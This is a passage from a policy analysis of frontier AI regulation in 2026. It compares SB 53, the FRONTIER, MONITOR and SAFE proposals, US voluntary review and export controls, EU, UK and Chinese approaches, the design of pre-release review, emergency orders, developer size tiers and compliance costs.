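Public reports also have gaps because developers may remove *trade secrets*, valuable facts that a company keeps from competitors, such as its training methods. California also allows redactions to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the removed text for five years.

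FRONTIER would improve on this by requiring developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so an official could check whether the redacted text was sensitive. But it would also add "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the grounds for redaction. A transparency report is partly meant to explain how a developer prevents risks, so a company could use that phrase to remove much of what readers most need. The regulations should limit this ground to details that would help someone defeat a safeguard.

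Reports are also more useful when they follow the same format. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) found that the flexibility of the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers encouraged a range of organisations to take part but made the first reports hard to compare. SB 53 has the same weakness because, according to a California Assembly analysis, it sets no particular standards for its disclosures. A regulator could require a few fixed entries, such as the version tested, the number of attempts and the result, and leave the rest to the developer.

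#### The first filings

California's SB 53 has been in force since January, and the public part of the first filings consists of frameworks and model reports. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. It also describes how the company grades capabilities, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Under SB 53, a system card can serve as the report for an individual model if it includes the required information. Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 go well beyond the minimum by explaining how the company reached its judgments on biological and chemical weapons.

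Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so the public cannot tell how many developers have filed them or what the filings contain. The state must start publishing anonymised information about incidents in 2027. That information may include little detail, because there are so few large developers that a detailed account of one theft would probably identify the victim.

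The public sees even less in Europe. Under the code, developers send the Commission their full frameworks and model reports, including test results and security measures, but they have to publish summaries only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Whistleblower channels

If a company decides that an event does not qualify as an incident, officials may hear about it only from an employee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California for relying on employees' tips, press reports and the attorney general's suspicions instead of checking compliance systematically.

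SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and share the disclosures every quarter with directors and officers, except any the employee has accused. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

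These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a hidden theft while fixing a server would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The committee analysis also notes that legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections, though contractors may see the problem first, particularly if a developer hires outside testers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois has its own confidential channels and protections against retaliation. The FRONTIER summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no whistleblower protections. The FRONTIER bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but an employee who used that channel would also need protection from being fired for it.

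## Designing a review before release

A report contains only what the developer knows, whereas a review has someone outside the company examine the model itself. A law that requires reviews has to specify who conducts them, what the reviewers may see, how long they have and what counts as passing. It must also specify what happens if they run out of time, who can stop a release and how the developer can appeal. In the second half of 2026, the United States reviewed models without a statute covering these points.

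### What the United States did in 2026

In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, using a law written for another purpose. The Office of Rep. Lieu, announcing a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, says the models' hacking abilities were so advanced that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. Export law is a poor fit because it controls what foreigners can obtain. An American criminal with access to Fable 5 would be just as dangerous as a foreign one, and a company that cannot tell its foreign users from its American ones may have to cut off everyone. The developer also has little chance to appeal, because the department's main statute in this field, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

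OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and reports that the government had cleared the model followed on 8 July. Executive Order 14409 had given officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review, so GPT-5.6 went through a review before the procedure was due. The public could not tell what standard the model had met, or what would have happened if it had failed.

The White House finished the framework in August but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists basic points that were still unclear in October: which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. The last point matters to the UK's AISI, which relies on developers for early access.

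President Trump signed the accord on audits and internal controls with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 September, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the White House unveiled the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, in early October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The SI Force is a task force of administration officials, not a regulator created by Congress.

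At its first meeting, on 15 October, the SI Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until about 12 February, to work out how the government should handle fast-moving AI. The SI Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity risks, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of the models themselves, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Emil Michael, a vice chair, took on setting up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

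On 3 December the SI Force and the companies agreed on dates for the accord's commitments. By 31 December each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for some of the standards they might be expected to check. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline and release several models before an auditor reported on any of them. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and Faisal reports no penalties for missing a date.

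### Whether this is licensing in all but name

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and the Center for American Progress and Hashim and colleagues describe it in similar terms. The charge is awkward for the administration, which CSIS says had focused on dismantling regulation it considered burdensome.

The administration replies that companies take part by choice. That is legally correct, because neither the order nor the accord requires anyone to take part. But a developer that released a model without submitting it for review would have to consider that the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down two leading models in June. A voluntary review backed by that possibility can have much the same effect as a licence. One use of export controls does not prove that the government would act against every company that refused, so the critics' case is plausible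 but not conclusive.

An informal licence may be worse for developers than a formal one, because a licensing statute would normally include a published standard, a deadline and a way to appeal. The current arrangement offers none of these in public. The criticism therefore supports putting the review into law at least as much as ending it.

### The proposals in Congress

The proposals differ mainly in who examines the model and whether it needs approval before release.

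| Proposal | Who examines the model or its safeguards | Approval before release | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Private assessor that the government licenses and the developer hires | Not required | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act (November revision) | Independent verification organizations | Not required | Federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Required | Federal government |
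| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Model must meet government standards | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a government licence | Not required | A court, at the government's request |

MONITOR follows an argument that its sponsor made in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them. SAFE would go beyond review by letting the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a developer's models improve, and by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

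The revised FRONTIER Act, outlined on 19 November, adds a catastrophic risk category for self-improving AI, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Act still has no binding federal safety standards.

None of these proposals is likely to become law in its present form. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

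### Who examines the model and what they can see

Government evaluators don't depend on a developer's fees, and those with security clearance can run tests that private firms cannot. Under SAFE, they would also be on site before the developer's staff started using a new model. But the government would have to compete for evaluators with the companies they examine.

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private organisations instead. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant for a licence as an *independent verification organization* would submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its tests, its procedure for correcting deficiencies, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. An organisation would lose its licence if its methods became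 obsolete. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless it had recommended an adequate remedy and the developer had not carried it out.

Letting each assessor propose its own methods encourages better ones, which is useful while the science is new. But two assessors might then test the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, and these should include a core set of tests that every assessor runs.

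The bill would require a developer to give its assessor prompt access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could impose confidentiality rules, but the assessor's report would have to describe any material limit on what the assessor could examine. This disclosure would take little effort and would let readers see which conclusions rested on incomplete evidence. However, the bill doesn't specify how deeply an assessor may test the model, and the depth of testing determines what the assessor can find.

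| Access | What it can reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public version of the model | How the finished product responds | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Version without safeguards | What the model is able to do | Testers must protect a more dangerous version |
| Permission to fine-tune the model | What a thief could make it do | Takes more time and computing power |
| Training records and internal logs | Warning signs that staff saw or missed | Exposes trade secrets |

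A review for catastrophic risk needs to test at least the version of the model without safeguards. If the developer plans to release the weights, reviewers should also fine-tune the model, because users will. Reviewers can do the testing and fine-tuning on the developer's computers, so that no copy of the weights leaves the company.

### How long a review should take

FRONTIER's July text does not set aside time for review before a model's release. An assessor would report at least every six months on the developer's safeguards as a whole. If it reported on 1 January and the developer released a new model on 1 February, the next regular report might not arrive until 1 July. The assessor would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that its earlier approval no longer held. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, but neither provision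 would delay the release. Congress could provide time for review by requiring developers to give the assessor a new model a fixed time before release, perhaps 30 days.

That is the maximum under Executive Order 14409, and GPT-5.6 reportedly received clearance in less than half that time. Another bill would have given the government 45 days of access, but opponents blocked it. The right length for a review depends on the test. An automated cyber test can take a few hours, but a laboratory trial like the one with novices would take more than 45 days.

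Reviewers can gain time by starting on an unfinished version of the model. For example, they might spend four weeks testing a checkpoint while training continues, then need only ten days with the final version to repeat the tests whose results could have changed. Some of the early work will be wasted if the last stage of training changes the model substantially.

The review period should begin when reviewers receive the access they need. Otherwise a developer could file its paperwork on 1 June, hand over the model version without safeguards on 26 June, and leave reviewers five days of a 30-day review. The law should also list what developers must supply, so that officials can't keep restarting the period by asking for more.

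#### When time runs out

If a review is late, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, but under the voluntary review the developer can release the model anyway, exposing the public to any problems the reviewers would have found.

American merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and normally wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they have to persuade a court to block the deal. A similar rule for AI could allow one 15-day extension if reviewers explained in writing what they still had to test. After that, the developer could release the model unless the government ordered it not to.

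This rule is reasonable only for models that stay on the developer's own computers, because the company can withdraw them later. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so developers should release weights only after the reviewers have finished.

### What counts as passing

Under the July version of FRONTIER, an assessor decides whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the Commerce Secretary can stop the model only for an *imminent* catastrophic risk. A model could therefore fail its assessment and remain on sale.

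Suppose an assessor finds that a model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen and recommends a new filter. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and answers that it will add the filter next year. The assessor has seven days to give an opinion, and calls the plan inadequate. Once the developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary, within 30 days of the original report, it has done everything the bill expressly requires. Regulations could specify when corrective action becomes compulsory, but the bill itself doesn't say that a failed assessment makes it so.

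Congress could require a 14-day pause on a new release after a negative opinion, while the Under Secretary decides what to do. This would give a private firm some power to delay another company's product, and some of the reviewing firm's objections would be mistaken. Keeping the pause short limits the harm, and a public official would still make the final decision.

SAFE would have the government set the standards. Developers would know in advance what their models had to achieve, and different reviewers would be more likely to agree. But written standards go out of date, and if every change requires formal rulemaking, officials may take longer to revise a test than developers take to surpass it. The law could fix the level of acceptable risk and let the testing body update the tests without a new regulation.

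### Stopping a release and appealing

An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a *provisional order*, which suspends or restricts a model on the basis of a preliminary judgment. The order could cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or channels. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The table shows the timetable if the developer waits as long as possible before asking for a hearing.

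| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 130 | A final order issued on day 40 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer that asked for a hearing on day 1 would get a decision by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse a week later if no final order followed. If the Secretary never decided, the order would still lapse on day 45, so a provisional ban could not continue indefinitely. A *final order* lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new written finding based on current facts each time.

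The appeal is weaker. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, who would be reviewing the Secretary's own order, and the Secretary has to show only "adequate evidence". Except for constitutional claims, no court could consider the provisional order until a final order replaced it. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. So a developer might lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge heard its case, and if the provisional order lapsed, the developer might never get a ruling.

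Some delay is justified in an emergency, but 45 days is long enough for a court to hold a quick hearing. Congress could let a judge review a provisional order after ten days while the order stays in force. The judge would have to weigh technical and perhaps classified evidence in a hurry, and might occasionally allow the release of a dangerous model.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, The Next Web reported, the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says this arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. The requirement to go to court first matters most for downloadable models. If a court took three weeks to rule, the weights could spread in the meantime and the ruling would achieve little. But the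 requirement would also protect developers from a Secretary who acted on weak evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection, because the government shut down its models in June.

#### Limits on the power

Under the July text, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A developer could sue over any other method. This would probably have ruled out the June export controls if such a risk was a substantial reason for them. Rep. Jay Obernolte promised "clear rules of the road" for developers when introducing the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and this clause would do much to provide them. But an official could still give a different reason, such as keeping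 American technology away from a foreign government, so the courts would have to determine the real reason.

The clause applies only to federal officials. California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a report that proposes letting the state issue its own emergency shutdown orders, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start work on its recommendations in January. The bar on new state rules in FRONTIER's original text did not mention emergency orders. A developer could therefore face state and federal orders with different conditions. Congress could avoid this by giving states a right to request a federal order and setting a deadline for the answer.

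An order also has to be enforceable. An order under FRONTIER would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, and a developer that violated it could be fined $10 million a day. But a large fine does not help if the developer can't reliably shut its model down. The bill from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to be able to do so, and Hashim and Irwin report that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for FRONTIER, also supports a kill switch.

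### Review in Europe, Britain and China

The EU doesn't require approval before release either. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious systemic risk, the Commission can order the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers date from August 2026. They resemble FRONTIER's more than MONITOR's, but unlike FRONTIER's, they aren't limited to imminent catastrophes.

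Britain separates testing from enforcement almost completely. AISI tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to stop a release. Developers may share more with a tester that can't punish them, and AISI has produced some of the best public evidence on cyber risk. But a developer can withhold a model or ignore the results, so this approach works only while developers cooperate.

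China comes closest to licensing. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. In practice, they need the filing before they open the service to the public. A national technical standard sets numerical pass marks. For example, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

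Most of the Chinese assessment concerns content, including political content that the government wants to suppress, so it is not a template for reviewing catastrophic risk. It also does not cover systems that a company uses only internally. But it shows that a government can publish pass marks, including one for excessive refusals, and still keep some test questions secret.

### Where reviews fail

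#### One agency sets and applies the standard

The National Security Agency both sets the threshold for cyber capability and applies it. Under SAFE, the government would similarly write the safety standards and use its own evaluators to test against them. This is a weakness because an agency that does both can lower the standard to clear a backlog or overlook a flaw in its own test, and nobody else is responsible for noticing.

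One remedy is to have one body write the standard and another run the tests. The Commerce Department's centre could write it, for instance, and licensed assessors or a national laboratory could apply it. A third party should also repeat a sample of the reviews. If the government carried out 40 reviews a year at $2 million each, repeating four would add $8 million, or 10%. People who no longer run tests may write standards that are hard to use, but a few staff exchanges between the two bodies would help.

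#### Too few skilled testers

FRONTIER is evidently designed to allow for a shortage of assessors. Developers would not have to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organisation with room for a client, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the first licence were issued as soon as the rules were due, developers would have until late August 2028 to hire an assessor. SAFE would also involve a delay, since most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

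A shortage of testers delays reviews or leaves models unexamined. Suppose a government team has 20 testers and each review occupies four of them for a month. The team can review five models at once, so if developers submit eight in the same month, three have to wait or go untested. Twelve more testers would let the team review all eight, but they would cost $6 million a year at $500,000 each, and some would have little to do in quieter months.

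Developers could pay for the extra staff through fees, provided the money went to the government and did not depend on the result of the review. The government could start with the models that appear most dangerous in the screening tests while it trains more people. Borrowing testers from AI companies would be faster, but they could not review models from their employer or its competitors. In such a small industry, that would exclude them from much of the work.

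#### Developers choose and pay their assessors

An assessor may lose the contract if its client fails the review. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could switch to another agency. FRONTIER forbids developers from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the result. For independent verification organizations, it leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

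If developers can choose their own assessors, a review can fail even when every assessor is honest. Suppose five assessors each have an independent 60% chance of rejecting a borderline model. The chance that at least one would accept it is about 92%, so a developer that knew their views could almost always find a favourable one.

The bill also protects a licensed assessor from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe follows. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would take the job, because one claim could bankrupt them. But the bill protects careless assessors too, so the threat of losing their licence would be their main incentive to be careful. Congress could permit claims for gross negligence up to a fixed limit, though this would raise insurance costs and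 perhaps reduce the number of applicants.

A better solution to the conflict over payment is for the Under Secretary to assign assessors and for developers to pay into a common fund. Assessors would then have no reason to please a particular client. They would need time to learn each new company's systems, so an assignment could last two or three years before another assessor took over. The government would also have to match assessors' skills to the models, and might do it badly.

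#### Political favour

The people who decide on a release may want to help a friendly company or punish a critic. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't prove that anyone changed a test result, but it does mean that a developer unhappy with a result might complain to the White House instead of producing better evidence.

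FRONTIER's July text provides only partial protection. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, which would make it harder to target a critic without good evidence. But these rules apply only when the Secretary issues an order. If an assessor referred a dangerous model and the Secretary did nothing because its developer was a political ally, the bill would not require the Secretary to explain why.

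Congress could require a written answer to every referral within seven days, with a copy to the committees that receive the orders. The answer could stay confidential while the danger lasted. Each answer would take officials' time during an emergency and create another sensitive document to protect. The testing centre should also publish its results on a fixed schedule, leaving out details that would help an attacker, so that people would notice if the White House held back an inconvenient result. A fixed term for the centre's director would add some independence, although the Constitution limits how far Congress can stop a president from dismissing officials. It would also make the director harder to replace if the centre's reviews were poor.

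## Matching duties to the size of the developer

Many of the reports and reviews that frontier AI laws require take about the same work whether a company has 15 employees or 15,000. Lawmakers deal with this through *proportionality*, the principle that a legal duty should be suited to its aim, no heavier than the aim requires, and bearable for whoever must carry it out. Bommasani and colleagues similarly advised California to adopt targeted measures that balance the technology's benefits and risks.

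An incident report meets all three conditions for almost any developer. Officials need to know quickly that someone has stolen a dangerous model, a short form is about the least burdensome way to tell them, and even a small firm can fill one in within a day. An outside assessment every six months also suits that danger, but a small firm might have to take most of its engineers off their normal work to answer the assessor's questions. Frontier laws therefore usually start with a test of the model and add a test of the developer for the heavier duties.

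The developer test can use revenue, spending or both. Revenue shows what a company can afford, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a stolen model can do the same damage however many customers its developer has. Spending on AI is more informative, because a company that has spent $10 billion can afford an assessor and is also more likely to have built a model that needs assessing.

California's SB 53 uses only revenue to measure a frontier developer's size. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large ones.

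### The three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives combines revenue with spending and measures both over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties the tier adds | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; incident reports | $1 million per violation per day |
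| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration and a fee; summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for failing to register |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Assessment by an independent verification organization at least every six months; written responses to its findings | $1 million per violation per day |

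Developers in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower tiers. An emergency order can apply to a frontier developer of any size, and anyone who wilfully violates such an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the two kinds of outside check to grading an essay. A professor can quickly see whether a student has answered the question, but judging the argument takes much longer. The compliance audit is like the quick check, and only very large developers have to pay for the slower one.

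Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, said it focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and not on start-ups, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That description fits the two upper tiers, but the lowest tier has no revenue or spending test. The earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), exempted companies with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous year. Dropping that exemption was sensible for incident reports, since officials need to hear about stolen weights even if the developer earns little.

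The July text also narrowed the top tier. Under the June draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have faced audits by licensed assessors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that these audits and the draft's data-sharing requirements could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets. Suppose a developer earned $600 million, $900 million and $1.5 billion in three successive years. It would have exceeded the June threshold every year, but its $3 billion total would be too low for the July text's top tier, however much it spent on AI.

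In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the introduced version as the bill's latest text. It is unclear whether Rep. Lori Trahan's November revision keeps the same tiers and penalties.

#### When a company moves up a tier

FRONTIER recalculates the totals on the first day of every month, which suits an industry where companies grow quickly. Suppose a developer makes its first sales in January 2027 and earns $100 million a month. Under a calendar-year rule like California's, it would not count as large until January 2028. With the same $500 million threshold but monthly recalculation, it would count as large by July 2027.

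The definition of *affiliate* is more of a problem. Both money tests include affiliates so that a rich parent company cannot avoid the rules by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But the July text defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or shares control through one. If a retailer with $20 billion in revenue owned an AI laboratory directly, its revenue might not count because there would be no intermediary. Congress could fix this by also covering direct control.

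#### Why the same fine weighs differently

The bill's maximum daily fine for most violations is $1 million. A laboratory with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 18 minutes, while a firm with $3 million in annual revenue needs four months. A court could fine the small firm less than the maximum, but the bill gives the court no factors to consider, whereas SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

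A cap based on revenue would be fairer. At 3%, it would be $900 million for the laboratory and $90,000 for the small firm. A developer with no revenue would face no fine, so its cap should depend on AI spending instead.

### Three developers and the gaps between tiers

The developers in this table are invented.

| | Large laboratory | Research start-up | Fine-tuning firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $40 billion | $30 million | $6 million |
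| AI spending over 36 months | $60 billion | $12 billion | $500,000 |
| Largest model | 5 × 10^26 operations, trained in-house | 3 × 10^26 operations, trained in-house | Downloaded model of 2 × 10^26 operations, fine-tuned for $40,000 |
| FRONTIER tier (July text) | Very large | Lowest | Lowest, if fine-tuning counts as training |
| Status under SB 53 | Large | Covered, but not large | Probably not covered |

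The large laboratory is in the right tier, but the start-up is in the bottom tier because its revenue is low, even though it has spent enough for the top one. It therefore needs no framework, audit or assessor. It also would not have to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use, although a company with almost no customers may use its best model mainly for its own research. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, is one such company. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product for sale.

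King identifies this gap and recommends that meeting either test be enough for the top tier. That would cover the start-up, but it would also bring in companies that have little to do with frontier AI. For example, a bank might have $90 billion in revenue over three years and $1.2 billion in AI spending, mostly on fraud detection. If it fine-tuned a downloaded model, and if fine-tuning counts as training, it would already be a large frontier developer under the July text. King's version would make it a very large one based on revenue alone and require it to hire an independent verification organization.

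Using spending alone would work better. The start-up would move to the top tier, but the bank would not. A developer that has spent $10 billion in three years can pay for an assessment even if its sales are low, so it doesn't need the protection of a revenue test.

The definition of spending would also need to be narrower. It covers AI development of any kind, including the bank's fraud detection, as well as security and evaluation. A start-up with enough revenue and $960 million in AI spending could therefore enter the large tier by spending another $40 million to protect its model weights. Congress could count only spending on general-purpose models and exclude security and testing, but companies would then have a reason to label ordinary research as testing.

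#### The firm that fine-tunes

A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model could face duties too heavy for the small amount of training it does. Suppose the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and the firm trains it further on a billion tokens of tax law. By the usual formula, the further training takes 2.4 × 10^20 operations, about a millionth of the original training. If this makes the firm a frontier developer, it has to publish a transparency report before selling its tax assistant and report any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Officials would learn almost nothing from the firm's transparency report that they could not learn from the original developer's.

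SB 53 mostly avoids this by basing duties on whether the developer itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25, several times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A fixed threshold for the added compute, such as 10^25, would be safer for the largest models.

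Neither approach covers changes that make a model more dangerous but take very little computation, such as removing its safeguards. A law that exempts light fine-tuning should still cover changes that remove safeguards.

### What compliance costs

Estimates of compliance cost usually begin with staff time. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its reporting rule in 2024, it estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year and expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. If it covered 15, that would be about 333 hours each. The total is the agency's own forecast of the time needed to answer its questions, which American agencies have to estimate when they propose to collect information.

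In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (2025) asked several language models to read an early version of New York's RAISE bill and estimate the work it would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. The highest estimate for later years is almost six times the lowest, so the method gives little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

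These figures can be compared with the budget for a training run of exactly 10^26 operations. On chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that capacity, the run needs about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million. The table also assumes that compliance staff cost $200 an hour.

| Estimate | Hours per company | Cost | Share of a $140 million run |
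|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, yearly reports | 333 | $67,000 | 0.05% |
| Rinehart, first year, lowest | 1,070 | $214,000 | 0.15% |
| Rinehart, first year, highest | 2,810 | $562,000 | 0.4% |

Even the highest cost estimate is a small expense for a company that trains its own frontier model, but it would be 14 times what the fine-tuning firm spent on its model. This difference supports exempting light fine-tuning much more strongly than exempting start-ups that pay for a full training run.

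Staff time can be a burden even when a developer can afford the expense. The upper estimate for later years, 1,600 hours, is most of one person's working year. At a start-up with 20 employees, that is nearly 5% of the workforce's time, and the person who knows the model well enough to write the report may also be training it.

The estimates leave out the most expensive duties in FRONTIER. A compliance audit that took ten people 500 hours each at $400 an hour would cost $2 million. A developer that only just meets the large tier's spending test spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so the audit would use 0.6% of one year's AI budget. Assessing whether the safeguards are adequate would cost more, because it requires testing the models as well as reading the records. Delays to a release, which these figures exclude, could cost even more.

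### Regulating the developer instead of the model

FRONTIER applies its money tests only after a developer has trained a model above 10^26. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that frontier regulation should focus on the big companies that develop the most powerful models. They argue that a feature of a company, such as its spending on AI research and development, could determine whether the regulation covers it.

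One argument for basing thresholds on a company's total spending is that a threshold for each model is fragile, because training compute misses some of what now makes models capable. Developers also update their models constantly, so a law based on individual models has to define when an update counts as a new model. Total spending covers all of a company's development work, at every stage.

Their other main argument is that many of the risks come from how a company behaves. A lab might protect its model weights badly, let AI agents change its code without review, or keep a dangerous internal model secret. Examining one released product would reveal little about any of these. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's controls and finances as a whole instead of approving each loan.

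Anthropic's disclosure in December strengthens the case for a spending test, because duties that apply only to models above 10^26 operations would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. A spending test would cover the company, which could then owe reports on all its leading models. It would also exempt the fine-tuning firm without a special rule.

The most serious objection is that a small company could build a dangerous model. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling about sixfold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train this year might cost under $30 million in two years. Supporters can reply that the biggest spenders will usually get there first, which gives officials time to prepare for the cheaper models that follow. But that time is no help if the big developers keep their models behind safeguards and the small one does not. King suggests a remedy that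 would work here, which is to count a model as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any one of a set of benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department.

Companies can also rearrange their accounts more easily than they can hide a training run. A cloud provider might give a start-up $2 billion worth of computing in exchange for shares. FRONTIER counts amounts "paid or incurred", and lawyers could argue about whether free computing qualifies. Two laboratories could split the cost of a model through a joint venture and each stay below the threshold. Regulators would need to value donated computing at its market price and count the full cost of a shared model toward each partner's total.

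Officials cannot tell from a company's size which of its models to examine. A laboratory might have 50 versions in use, most of them harmless. Thresholds based on company spending therefore work best alongside tests of each model. Spending should determine which companies need a framework, an auditor and regular reports on internal use, and the tests should determine which models need a full review. Smaller companies would need to provide a notice and a test only for models that exceeded a low threshold for training compute or reached the benchmark score.

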